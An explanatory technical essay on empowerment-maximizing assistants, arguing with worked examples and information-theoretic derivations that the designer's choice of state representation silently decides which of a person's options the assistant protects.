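# State representation as a hidden value judgment in empowerment-based assistance

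## What an empowerment-maximizing assistant computes

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much an agent (anything that perceives and acts, such as an animal, robot or person) can influence what happens later through its actions. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire proposed it in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for robots and simulated creatures, and later work applied it to helping people. An empowerment-maximizing assistant is a robot or program that helps a person by increasing the range of outcomes the person can bring about. It is goal-agnostic, meaning it forms no belief about what the person wants.

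Suppose a household robot has time for one of two jobs before its owner comes home. It can clear the boxes blocking the garden door, which would let the owner reach four places instead of three, or it can repair a lamp stuck on one of its eight brightness settings. To compare how many options each job would leave the owner, the robot needs a way to count them. If it counts places, it will clear the boxes. If it counts combinations of place and brightness, it will repair the lamp, because three places times eight settings makes 24 combinations, while clearing the boxes would leave only four.

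### Actions, outcomes and bits

The same flat can illustrate most of the terms. A *state* is a full description of the modelled world at one moment. A model that records the owner's place (four possibilities) and the lamp's setting (eight) has 32 states. An *observation* is what a sensor reports about the state. A motion detector in the garden that reports only "someone" or "no one" has two possible observations, each shared by many states. An *action* is one move open to the person at one step, and the *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that the calculation covers. With five possible actions per step and a horizon of two, there are 25 possible action sequences. An *outcome* is one distinct result at the end of the horizon, but the mathematics does not specify which results count as distinct.

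*Entropy* is uncertainty, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. *Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a person presses one of eight buttons at random and each button lights its own bulb, an onlooker who sees only the bulbs learns which button the person pressed, so the mutual information between button and bulb is 3 bits. If the buttons share bulbs in pairs, the onlooker can only narrow the choice to two buttons, and the mutual information falls to 2 bits. If the bulbs never light, it is zero.

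In symbols, with $A$ for the action, $S$ for the result and $H$ for entropy:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the result before anyone knows the action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

### The definition and its simplest case

The definition of empowerment dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, went looking for a single utility function that could serve any organism or machine. They noticed that quite different things animals strive for have something in common. Sugar gives a bacterium time to move to more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more things to do. In each case the creature ends up with more options. Counting the available actions would be the obvious way to measure this, but several actions may lead to the same result, and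 one action may lead to different results on different occasions. So they treated the agent's actions as a message, and what the agent's sensor reads some steps later as the received signal. The measure they needed was then already to hand in Claude Shannon's theory of communication, under the name of channel capacity:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions that starts at time $t$, $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading at the end of the sequence, and $p(a^n)$ is a probability distribution over sequences. The agent's empowerment at time $t$ is the most information, in bits, that the final reading can give about which sequence was chosen, across all choices of $p(a^n)$.

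In the original formula, the result of the agent's actions is a sensor reading. Later papers often use the state of the world instead. Catenacci Volpi and Polani point out in *Goal-Directed Empowerment* that the two are the same when the agent can observe the whole state.

Empowerment is calculated with the action probabilities that maximize mutual information, because assuming that the agent picks its actions uniformly at random can understate its control over the outcome. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent picks at random, it almost always ends up in the first state, and the mutual information between action and final state is about 0.08 bits, even though the agent can choose either state. Giving the hundredth action a probability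 of one half raises the mutual information to its maximum of 1 bit, the correct value for two options.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe the distribution that achieves the maximum as a device for scoring a state. The distribution does not predict behaviour. Their version of the measure lets the person react to events along the way, whereas the 2005 version fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. It also considers the entire path through the states instead of only the final one.

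In a deterministic world, one without chance, the formula collapses into a count. Each action sequence then leads to exactly one outcome, so once the sequence is known no uncertainty about the outcome is left, and the second term of the mutual information is zero. What remains is the entropy of the outcome. That entropy is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and for $N$ outcomes it equals

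$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2 N$$

Eight reachable outcomes give 3 bits of empowerment, sixteen give 4, and each further doubling adds one bit. A single reachable outcome gives zero, no matter how many actions lead to it.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv), a second paper from the same year, works this out for an agent on an endless square grid. At each step the agent can move to one of four neighbouring cells or stay put, and its sensor measures its position. It can reach 5 cells within one step, 13 within two and 61 within five. Over five steps it has 3,125 possible action sequences, but most end in the same cell as others, so its empowerment is $\log_2 61$, or about 5.93 bits.

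Empowerment is lower when actions have random effects. A two-position switch gives 1 bit of empowerment if it always works, but only about 0.53 bits if it does the opposite of what the person intended one time in ten. Empowerment therefore depends on reliable control, and outcomes the agent cannot steer towards add nothing, however many there are. The deterministic count is enough for most of the arguments about representation.

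Klyubin and colleagues summed up the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They also made the stronger claim that the measure is universal, in that it does not depend on the task or on the "meaning" of actions and states. That universality is a large part of its appeal to anyone who wants to build an assistant without first deciding what counts as help.

### From an agent's own options to another person's

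An agent that maximizes its own empowerment predicts the state each available action would lead to, computes the empowerment available there, and takes the action that leads to the highest value. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, describe a robot near a cliff. The robot may prefer a spot from which it could jump, since jumping is one more option. It would not jump if the fall would break it, because it would then have no options left.

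Their main proposal keeps this procedure but uses the human's empowerment instead of the robot's. The robot still chooses among its own actions, but it scores each resulting state by how much information could flow from the human's actions to the human's later sensor readings. The calculation finds the probabilities over the human's action sequences that would maximize this information. These probabilities are hypothetical and used only to produce the score, which the robot then uses to choose its actual next action.

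In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way. The beam is harmless to the robot, whose body can block it. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk on, and low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. When the robot is far from both, its exact position makes no difference. Nobody programmed a rule about lasers or personal space. Salge and Polani hoped that this kind of behaviour could serve some of the purpose of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which tell robots to protect humans but rely on words like "harm" that no one has managed to define for a machine. They did not offer it as a complete account of ethical conduct, and they called the horizon a critical limitation. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead can stop a fall into a pit, but it would need a far longer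 horizon to favour a restriction that reduces the person's freedom now and increases it years later, as many environmental laws do.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), turned the idea into a training method. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and gave the assistant a reward with two parts:

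$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The assistant's objective has two parts, and neither includes the person's goal. The first covers things unrelated to that goal, such as avoiding collisions. The second is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight that the designer sets.

### The case for leaving goals out

The usual alternative is goal inference. The assistant starts with a list of goals the person might have, gives each a probability, and raises the probability of those that fit what the person does. It then helps with the likeliest goal. This can fail if the assistant has a poor model of how people act on their goals. It can also fail if the true goal is missing from the list. More observation can't fix this, because a missing goal has probability zero, and the ordinary rules for updating probabilities keep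 it there. The assistant instead raises the probability of wrong goals, and may grow more confident in them while becoming less useful.

Du and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that operates four doors, A to D. The person wants to go through C. A goal-inferring robot mistakes B for the goal and opens that door. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would add no empowerment, because the person can't fit through A, and D is only a second way into the place behind C. The person walks through C, and the robot did not need to identify C as the goal.

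A longer list of goals doesn't fully solve the problem, because the assistant then needs more evidence to tell the goals apart and may do damage while it is still unsure. Du and colleagues found in their own simulations that goal inference works better than empowerment when the list is short and contains the right goal. Empowerment is therefore meant for cases in which nobody can write a good list of goals.

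They have another argument, which would hold even if the assistant knew the goal. If heavy objects block a hallway and someone needs to get to the far end, a robot could carry the person there or move the objects and let the person walk. Both reach the goal, but only moving the objects leaves the person in charge of getting there, so that kind of help will score higher on a measure of the person's own control.

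Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, add that people often act against their stated goals, may not know what their goals are, and change their minds. They compare the assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make its own choices rather than prescribing the best result. Their method uses learned representations to estimate *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between a person's actions and later states, computed from how the person and the assistant actually behave rather than from the choice of actions that would maximize it. A person who could open any of eight doors but only ever uses two, equally often, has an empowerment of 3 bits and an effective empowerment of 1 bit.

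### The list that remains

In the four-door example, the robot leaves D shut because D leads to the same location as C. If only locations count, opening D would add nothing. But if the way through C runs past a dog that the person is afraid of, the person has good reason to count the two routes as separate options, and a robot that worked from a description of routes would open D as well. The robot in the example has no list of goals, but it does have a rule for when two results are the same, and that rule came from whoever described the scene.

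Klyubin and colleagues recognized this difficulty in 2005, using the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if only the page showing at the end counts, but not if the sight and feel of the moving hand count too. They defined results by what the agent's own sensors detect, so a difference the agent never perceives does not count. This gives a definite answer for a robot that raises its own empowerment, because the robot already has its sensors. The approach does not carry over easily to an assistant. The assistant has to work from some model of what the person can do and perceive, which Salge and Polani admit is "not a trivial problem", and somebody has to supply that model or set up the training that produces it.

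Some recent formal definitions of empowerment make this dependence on the state representation explicit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a matrix to select which components of the future state enter the calculation, with the full state as the special case in which the matrix selects every component. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) requires a "resolution convention", among other things, to be specified before empowerment has a value.

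The assistant therefore still needs a list of outcomes, even though it no longer needs a list of goals. The person who writes that list, or the training process that generates it, determines which of someone's options the assistant will try to protect and which it can close off without counting it as a loss. The thesis under examination is that choosing these outcomes is a judgment about what matters to people, made in a part of the system where few would look for one.

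## How a description of the world fixes the count of outcomes

A *representation* is any rule that turns states or observations into the description used to compute empowerment. It may be a camera, a list of variables or a trained network. Mathematically, it is a function $f$ that maps each state $s$ to an outcome $f(s)$. States with the same value of $f$ count as one outcome, so $f$ defines a *partition*, a division of all the states into groups with each state in exactly one group.

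The flat in the earlier example had 32 states, one for each combination of four places and eight lamp settings. A function that returns only the place partitions them into four groups of eight. A function that returns both place and lamp setting puts each state in its own group. The second partition is *finer* than the first, and the first *coarser* than the second, because the second splits the first's groups without merging any. Partitioning by place alone is neither finer nor coarser than partitioning by lamp setting alone, because each merges states that the other separates.

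An assistant's designer has to settle on some partition, so it helps to know exactly what a change of partition does to the numbers.

### Merging outcomes can only lose information

Replacing a state with its group never increases the information that the result gives about the action. This is the *data-processing inequality*:

$$I(A; f(S)) \le I(A; S)$$

Anyone who knows the exact state can work out its group, and so can infer anything about the action that the group would let them infer, but knowing only the group isn't enough to recover the state. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out that random processing can't add information about the action either, so the inequality also covers a description that blurs the state with noise.

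The proof takes a few lines. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017), a paper about sorting events into two classes, does it by splitting up the same quantity in two ways. Applied to actions and states, the quantity is the information that the state and its group together give about the action:

$$I(A; S, f(S)) = I(A; S) + I(A; f(S) \mid S)$$

$$I(A; S, f(S)) = I(A; f(S)) + I(A; S \mid f(S))$$

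The last term in the first line is the extra information from the group for someone who already knows the state. There isn't any, so the term is zero. Setting the two lines equal then gives the form in which *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) states the result:

$$I(A; f(S)) = I(A; S) - I(A; S \mid f(S))$$

The term after the minus sign can't be negative. It equals the information lost by merging, which is what an observer could have learned about the action from seeing which member of the group occurred.

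These equations hold for one fixed set of action probabilities. Empowerment uses the best set, which may change with the description, but the inequality still holds. Under the probabilities that are best for the coarse description, the fine description gives at least as many bits as the coarse one, and switching to the fine description's own best probabilities cannot lower that number. In a deterministic world, the argument reduces to the fact that merging groups never raises the number of groups a person can reach.

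Nobody can therefore choose a representation by maximizing empowerment, because the finest one always scores at least as high as any other. *Empowerment – An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes experiments in which a genetic algorithm evolved an agent's sensors to maximize its empowerment. The experimenters added a small penalty for each sensor to avoid degenerate solutions. They had to choose the size of that penalty themselves, because empowerment does not penalize detail.

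The finest description is not a safe default either, because it can give every situation the same empowerment. In a 10-by-10 maze, an agent that chooses among five actions at each of five steps has between 3.46 and 5.52 bits of empowerment, depending on where it starts, if the outcome is its final position. If the outcome also includes every action it took, all 3,125 action sequences count as different outcomes, and every cell scores $\log_2 3125$, or about 11.6 bits. An agent that maximizes empowerment then has no reason to prefer one cell to another. Salge, Glackin and Polani call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so knowledgeable and powerful that they needed limited human avatars to interact meaningfully with the world. The coarsest description has the same problem, because with a single outcome every cell scores zero. Empowerment can rank situations only when the description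 lies between these extremes.

### Ada's four rooms and six lamps

Ada uses a wheelchair. Boxes in the hall confine her to one room, and she can't reach the switches of the six lamps in her flat. Her assistant has time to do only one of two jobs. It can clear the hall, so that she can be in any of four rooms after her next move, counting the one she is in, or it can hand her a panel that sets all six lamps on or off in one move while she stays where she is. The horizon is one move, and nothing malfunctions.

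A full description has four rooms and $2^6 = 64$ lamp patterns, which makes 256 states. If the assistant clears the hall, Ada can reach four of them, one for each room with the lamps unchanged, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If it hands her the panel, she can reach 64, one for each lamp pattern in her current room. Her empowerment is then 6 bits, so the assistant hands her the panel.

If the description includes only the room, clearing the hall is still worth 2 bits, but the panel is worth nothing because all 64 lamp patterns are now the same outcome. The assistant therefore clears the hall.

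A third designer might think that light matters but that tracking six lamps separately is too much detail, and so include the room and whether any lamp is on. The panel then gives Ada two outcomes, "all off" and "at least one on", so it is worth 1 bit. Clearing the hall is still worth 2 bits, so the assistant clears it.

| What the description includes | Possible outcomes | Clear the hall | Hand over the panel | Assistant's choice |
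|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room and all six lamps | 256 | 2 bits | 6 bits | Panel |
| Room only | 4 | 2 bits | 0 bits | Hall |
| Room and whether any lamp is on | 8 | 2 bits | 1 bit | Hall |

Ada, her flat and the two jobs are the same in every row. In both columns of bits, neither coarser description scores higher than the full one, as the data-processing inequality requires. But the inequality applies to each job separately and doesn't limit how the gap between two jobs can change. Merging lamp patterns lowers the panel's score by 5 or 6 bits and leaves the cleared hall's score unchanged, which is enough to reverse their order.

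The assistant hands over the panel whenever the description distinguishes more than four lamp patterns. If the designer records only how many lamps are on, there are seven patterns, worth about 2.8 bits, so the assistant again hands over the panel. If the description includes only two of the six lamps, the jobs tie at 2 bits each. None of these figures depends on whether Ada is thirsty or whether the kitchen is across the hall.

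The horizon, action set and human policy in such a model are separate from the representation. The horizon is the number of moves ahead that the calculation covers. The action set contains the moves available to the person in the model. The human policy is how the person chooses among those moves, and it has no effect on empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare leaving it out to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell". A different horizon or action set can change the numbers, but only the representation determines which of the resulting states count as the same outcome.

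### Which distinctions add empowerment

A finer partition often leaves empowerment unchanged. In a deterministic world, it increases empowerment exactly when it separates two states that the person can reach and that used to count as one. If Ada's assistant started to distinguish whether the street lights outside were on, the number of possible outcomes would double, but Ada could reach no more of them than before.

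The same goes for things that change at random. Suppose the description also includes the pattern of dust on the floor, which has 1,000 equally likely forms and shifts at random whatever Ada does. The number of states rises from 256 to 256,000, and the uncertainty about the final state rises by about 10 bits. But knowing Ada's action doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the dust, so both terms in the formula for mutual information rise by the same amount and their difference doesn't change. The jobs are still worth 2 and 6 bits. If Ada had a fan that could blow the dust into different patterns, the differences between those patterns would start to count.

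In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues computed an agent's empowerment over five steps from every cell of a grid with a box in the middle. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensors could detect the box's position. When the box was fixed in place, detecting it made no difference, and empowerment was lower near the box because it was in the way. When the agent could push the box but not detect it, empowerment was the same everywhere, as if there were no box. When it could do both, empowerment was highest close to the box, because two paths to the same cell could leave the box in different places. The agent could bring about the same states of the world in these last two versions, but detecting the box changed which states counted as different. That change gave an agent otherwise indifferent to where it stood a reason to approach the box.

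Simulated flocks provide weaker evidence for the same point. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, 125 agents each maximized their empowerment over their own heading, and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In an earlier simulation by Charlesworth and Turner, each agent instead maximized the number of different views it could reach, and the agents stayed together and flew the same way. The choice of sensor probably explains part of the difference, but the simulations also used different methods and kinds of action, so comparing them can't show how much.

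The rule about random events has an exception. The unreliable two-position switch from earlier, which misfires one time in ten, gives about 0.53 bits. If the description also includes whether the switch misfired, the value rises to 1 bit, because an onlooker who sees the lamp and knows about the misfire can work out which way the person pushed the switch. Yet the person can't influence the misfire and controls the lamp no better than before. A finer partition raises the value exactly when the person's action changes the odds among states that used to share a group. Adding dust that drifts independently of everything else therefore doesn't raise the value, but adding the misfire does, because whether a lit lamp goes with a misfire depends on what the person did.

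How a model divides up present states can matter as much as how it divides up future ones. If pushing the switch up turns the lamp on in half of all flats and off in the other half, an assistant whose model lumps all the flats together finds no connection between switch and lamp, and computes an empowerment of zero. If its model represents the two kinds of flat separately, it computes 1 bit for each. Salge, Glackin and Polani give the general result that average empowerment never falls when the calculation uses more information about the starting situation.

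Renaming outcomes one to one does not change empowerment. If Ada's assistant identifies the rooms by colour instead of by number, the colours can be translated back into numbers. The data-processing inequality then applies in both directions, so the two empowerment values must be equal. A description therefore affects empowerment only through how it groups states into outcomes.

### Resolution and noise

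Lamps and rooms can be counted one by one, but many things people control, such as the position of a chair or the temperature of a bath, vary continuously and have no natural groups to count. Du and colleagues write that counting distinct states "becomes meaningless" in such cases, and they used the variance of the final states as a proxy.

Empowerment can still be defined as a channel capacity, but without noise that capacity is usually infinite. If a person could set a dial to any real number and a sensor could read it perfectly, one turn of the dial could carry an unlimited number of digits. A computer simulation has finite precision, so its answer is finite, but it is still useless because almost every action sequence ends in a slightly different number, and empowerment then equals the logarithm of the number of sequences.

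One remedy is to cut the continuous range into intervals, or bins. Salge, Glackin and Polani show how this can go wrong. Their example is an agent that can move 0.2 units per step along a line, with a description that rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.0 the agent can get to 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has no empowerment. From 1.5 it can get to 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it has 1 bit. The line is the same everywhere, so the difference comes entirely from the rounding. An assistant that used this description would steer people towards the edges of its bins. If the agent's real sensor rounded this way, the extra bit would be legitimate, since the agent could tell the two results apart at 1.5 but not at 1.0.

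The other remedy is to assume noise. In the simplest case the result is the person's action plus a random error with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. If $P$ is the largest average squared size that the actions may have, and $N$ is the variance of the error, then

$$\mathfrak{E} = \frac{1}{2} \log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right)$$

The ratio $P/N$ is the *signal-to-noise ratio*. Suppose Ada can position her chair along a corridor with a typical spread of 1 metre and a typical error of 10 centimetres. The spread is ten times the error, so $P/N$ is 100 and her empowerment is about 3.3 bits, roughly what ten separate positions would give her. If the error is 1 centimetre, $P/N$ is 10,000 and she has about 6.6 bits, or roughly a hundred positions. The size of the error determines roughly how far apart two positions must be to count as separate.

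A tenfold finer resolution means a noise variance 100 times smaller. When the signal-to-noise ratio is high, the 1 in the formula hardly matters, and each such refinement adds $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, without limit. When the ratio is low, the same refinement adds much less. Going from a ratio of 0.01 to a ratio of 1 adds only about half a bit.

Some of the noise in such a model represents physical effects that an engineer can measure, such as slipping wheels and shaking hands. Some is added for mathematical reasons. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* adds noise to what the agents observe, partly to model a realistic sensor and partly to keep the capacity finite. For an assistant, the assumed noise determines how small a difference in the person's surroundings still counts as a different outcome. An engineer can't determine by measuring the wheels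 whether a chair 1 centimetre further to the left is a new outcome for Ada.

Even a change of units can alter the result if the engineer is careless. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, warns that the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on how one describes it. Mutual information avoids this problem because it is a difference between two entropies, and a change of scale shifts both by the same amount, provided the noise is rescaled too. An engineer who switches from metres to centimetres but leaves the noise variance at its old numerical value makes the description a hundred times finer, which adds about 6.6 bits at a high signal-to-noise ratio.

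When a description contains several continuous quantities, their noise levels determine how much each counts relative to the others. Suppose one job would let Ada position her chair along a long corridor with a typical spread of 2 metres, and another would give her a dimmer whose brightness she can vary with a typical spread of 20 percentage points. If the engineer assumes an error of 10 centimetres in position and 1 point in brightness, both jobs are worth about 4.3 bits. Reducing the assumed brightness error to 0.1 points raises the dimmer to 7.6 bits, so it ranks above the corridor. Reducing the assumed position error to 1 centimetre instead raises the corridor to 7.6 bits and reverses the ranking.

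Making everything finer by the same factor doesn't preserve the ranking either. When a person has several independent controls, the formula becomes a sum with one term for each, and the total power $P$ has to stretch across all of them:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{P_1 + P_2 + \dots \le P} \; \sum_i \frac{1}{2} \log_2\left(1 + \frac{g_i P_i}{N}\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gain of control $i$, meaning how strongly it acts on the result, and $P_i$ is its share of the power. Suppose one job gives Ada a single control with a gain of 10, and another gives her two controls with a gain of 4 each. If $P/N$ is 0.1, the single control is worth 0.50 bits and the pair 0.26 bits. If the resolution is ten times finer, $P/N$ is 10, and the single control is worth 3.3 bits and the pair 4.4 bits. As the resolution gets finer, the number of controls comes to matter more than the strength of the best one.

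Salge, Glackin and Polani report a reversal of this kind in a simulated pendulum with a motor at its hinge. With a weak motor, a controller that maximized empowerment swung the pendulum up and balanced it there. When they raised the power limit far enough, the pendulum stayed hanging at the bottom, because a strong motor could move it to the other positions from there. They changed only the power, but the formula uses only the ratio of power to noise, so assuming a less noisy sensor would have had the same effect as fitting a stronger motor.

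## Raw observations and options nobody cares about

A designer who doesn't want to decide which differences matter can count every different sensor reading as a different outcome. A small grey-scale camera with 64 by 64 pixels and 256 shades can produce $256^{4096}$ different pictures, which would take 32,768 bits to tell apart. A person can bring about only a tiny share of these pictures, but changing the fold of a curtain or the angle of a spoon counts as a different outcome, just as getting out of bed does.

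### Sand, suffering, a Rubik's cube and three stars

*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), an anonymous submission to the Agency Challenge research hackathon, criticizes measuring empowerment by the number of states a person can reach. An assistant could inflate that number by giving people astronomically many ways to rearrange the sand in a desert, or a million new ways to make themselves suffer that they would never use. Someone holding a Rubik's cube could in principle turn it into any of its arrangements, but may have no idea how. Because three stars orbiting each other form a chaotic system, someone with a little energy to push them around could bring about very different distant futures, but couldn't predict which push would lead to which future.

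In the sand and suffering examples, the person has real control because they can pick an option and get it. The sand patterns are trivial, but the ways to suffer are bad, and someone could do harm by setting one off by mistake. In the cube and stars examples, the person can reach many states but can't aim at any of them. A few lessons would teach the cube's owner what they need to know, but no lesson would help with the stars, because errors too small to notice grow as fast as the effects of the person's pushes.

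### Three measures compared

The submission criticizes counting states, which is not quite the same as measuring channel capacity. Capacity is hard to compute in large worlds, so researchers often simulate a person who acts at random, then count the different end states or, as Du and colleagues did, take their variance (the average squared distance from the average end state). Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques used the diversity of reachable states in their 2022 work on altruistic agents.

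Suppose an assistant can repair a lamp switch, turn on a television that shows only static, or provide a tray of sand with 20 ridges. The static is 20 pixels that turn black or white at random, whatever the person does. The person can raise or flatten all the ridges in one move. The description records the lamp and every pixel and ridge as 0 or 1, and the simulation runs 1,000 random trials.

The repaired switch gives 1 bit of capacity, two end states and a variance of 0.25. The sand tray has $2^{20}$ patterns, so its capacity is 20 bits. Random trials rarely repeat a pattern, so they yield about 1,000 different end states, and the variance is 20 times 0.25, or 5. The static matches the sand on end states and variance, but its capacity is zero because the picture carries no information about what the person did. An assistant that maximized either shortcut, the number of end states or the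 variance, would turn on the static rather than repair the switch.

The variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[S \mid A]) + \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(S \mid A)]$$

The first term on the right is the spread that the person's actions account for. The second is the spread that remains when the person repeats the same actions. For the sand, the whole 5 is in the first term, and for the static it is in the second. Mutual information subtracts the corresponding uncertainty, $H(S \mid A)$, whereas the plain variance and count leave it in. A designer can correct the variance by running each action sequence several times and subtracting the second term. In a simulation without chance events, that term is zero, so the shortcut doesn't cause this error.

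Experiments support the claim that capacity ignores noise. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes an agent in a four-room grid that reached the same empowerment with and without two distractors moving at random in its view. In a second test, the agent saw pairs of handwritten digits. Its actions affected which digits appeared, but the handwriting was random, so there were $60{,}000^2$, or 3.6 billion, possible pictures. The agent's empowerment was equivalent to 99.5 outcomes, close to the 100 possible pairs of digits.

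In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) prove that an agent can maximize its empowerment while ignoring every feature that it cannot influence and that does not affect what it can influence. They also trained agents on a maze, a simulated walking robot and a kitchen seen through a camera, adding random noise to the agents' observations. The variance of the learned representations was at least about a thousand times larger when real features changed than when the noise did.

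Another of their proofs, however, shows that the learned representation separates all states that differ in anything relevant to control, even if nobody cares about the difference. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and requires that, for any two states, the agent can reach both from some common starting point in the same number of steps. Their experiments added only noise that the agents couldn't influence, so they did not test trivial details that the agents could control.

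The million ways to suffer provide about 20 bits of capacity, much like the sand. Effective empowerment depends on how the person actually behaves, so it would not rise if the person never used those ways to suffer, but it also would not rise for a fire escape that nobody has needed yet.

A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, and turning it involves no chance, so given enough turns its capacity is about 65 bits for an expert and a beginner alike. Capacity measures how much an onlooker with a perfect model of the cube could learn from the result about which turns the person made. It doesn't measure whether the person could have chosen turns that produce a pattern they want. Effective empowerment computed from single turns has the same flaw, because the result depends entirely on the turns even when a beginner twists at random.

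One solution is to compute the information from skills, meaning whole ways of behaving, as *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) does when it defines effective empowerment. A beginner who can only leave the cube alone or scramble it has two skills, and so at most 1 bit of effective empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer another solution, *goal revelation*, which is the information that the course of events gives about the person's goal. Random twisting scores zero, but computing goal revelation requires a list of possible goals, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

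For the three stars, capacity depends on what the model treats as known. If it contains their exact positions and nothing else disturbs them, a million possible pushes can lead to a million different futures, which gives a capacity of about 20 bits. Suppose instead that unrecorded disturbances are typically ten times as large as the pushes. As long as the chaos magnifies both in proportion, the signal-to-noise ratio cannot rise above 1/100, and the capacity is about 0.007 bits, even though the variance grows a millionfold if distances grow a thousandfold. An assistant that plans in an exact simulation would therefore overrate chaotic situations even if it computed capacity correctly.

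| Case | Channel capacity | Different end states in 1,000 random trials | Variance of end states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired lamp switch | 1 bit | 2 | 0.25 |
| Television static | 0 bits | About 1,000 | 5 |
| Sand tray | 20 bits | About 1,000 | 5 |
| A million ways to suffer | About 20 bits | About 1,000 | Depends on the scale for pain |
| Rubik's cube | About 65 bits | About 1,000 | Same for expert and beginner |
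| Three stars, exact model | About 20 bits | About 1,000 | Grows with the chaos |
| Three stars, unrecorded disturbances | About 0.007 bits | About 1,000 | Grows with the chaos |

### The noisy television

Researchers working on curious agents met a related problem earlier. These agents are rewarded for surprise, often measured as the error in their predictions of what they will see next. Random static never becomes predictable, so the reward for watching it never stops. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes an agent that should be searching a maze for a valuable goal but also has a television remote control. Every press brings up something unpredictable, so the agent stays with the television. The paper calls this "couch-potato" behaviour and reports that Burda and colleagues observed it in experiments for *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018).

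Restricting the agent's description to things that depend on its own actions did not solve the problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that Burda and colleagues showed that an approach based on inverse dynamics, which keeps whatever helps identify the agent's action, also failed when the agent had the remote control. The picture probably stayed in the description because, once the agent holds the remote, a change of picture is evidence that it pressed the button.

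*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one the agent turns on with a button. Static that is already on adds no empowerment. A button that brings up a random new picture adds about 1 bit, because the final picture shows only whether the person pressed it. A remote that selects any of 100 fixed channels adds $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. A curious agent, which seeks novelty, would lose interest in the fixed channels once it had learned them, but might watch random pictures forever. An empowerment-maximizing assistant would value the 100 channels just as highly after a year, because the person would still control them.

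Remedies for the noisy television therefore don't carry over to empowerment. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, tested seven exploration methods on three gridworld tasks with an added random distractor that depended on the agent's actions. The methods without an ensemble (a set of separately trained prediction models) fell to near-zero success, while two methods that reward disagreement within an ensemble kept solving the tasks. The models in an ensemble come to agree once they have all learned what to expect on average from a random picture, and the reward then fades. They would also come to agree about a panel of settings, but that would not reduce the panel's empowerment.

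*Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) separates distractors that the algorithm controls from those it doesn't, and says the uncontrolled ones may be harder to deal with. It also suggests that learning to represent the controllable ones can help an agent generalize. That is reasonable for a robot building its own skills, but when an assistant counts someone else's options, the controllable distractors are the ones that distort the count. None of these experiments gave an assistant a choice between helping a person and supplying a controllable distraction.

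### The Sokoban case

The hackathon submission contains a small example of an assistant facing a misleading choice. It uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but can't pull them, so a bad push may be impossible to undo. A person in a corner of the grid can't get a box out of a small room. A helper can push the box out, but exists for only five steps. It can push the box up into a large room, where the person could move it to eight places, or sideways into a corridor, where the person could move it to only two or three.

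When places are counted, the large room is worth 3 bits and the corridor at most 1.6, so the helper pushes the box into the large room. The person wants the box on one of the targets, which are in the corridor, and can never get it there from the large room. The author played through this case by hand and did not train an agent on it, so it shows what the measure recommends but not how often a trained system would meet such a layout.

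The person can control all eight places, so noise isn't the cause, and a perfect calculation of capacity would recommend the same push. A coarser description that recorded only whether the box was on a target could reverse the choice, because the large room would then offer one outcome, while the corridor could offer two. But the designer has to know that targets matter in order to write that description. The submission's remedy, to weigh the goals a person might turn out to have, also requires a judgment about goals.

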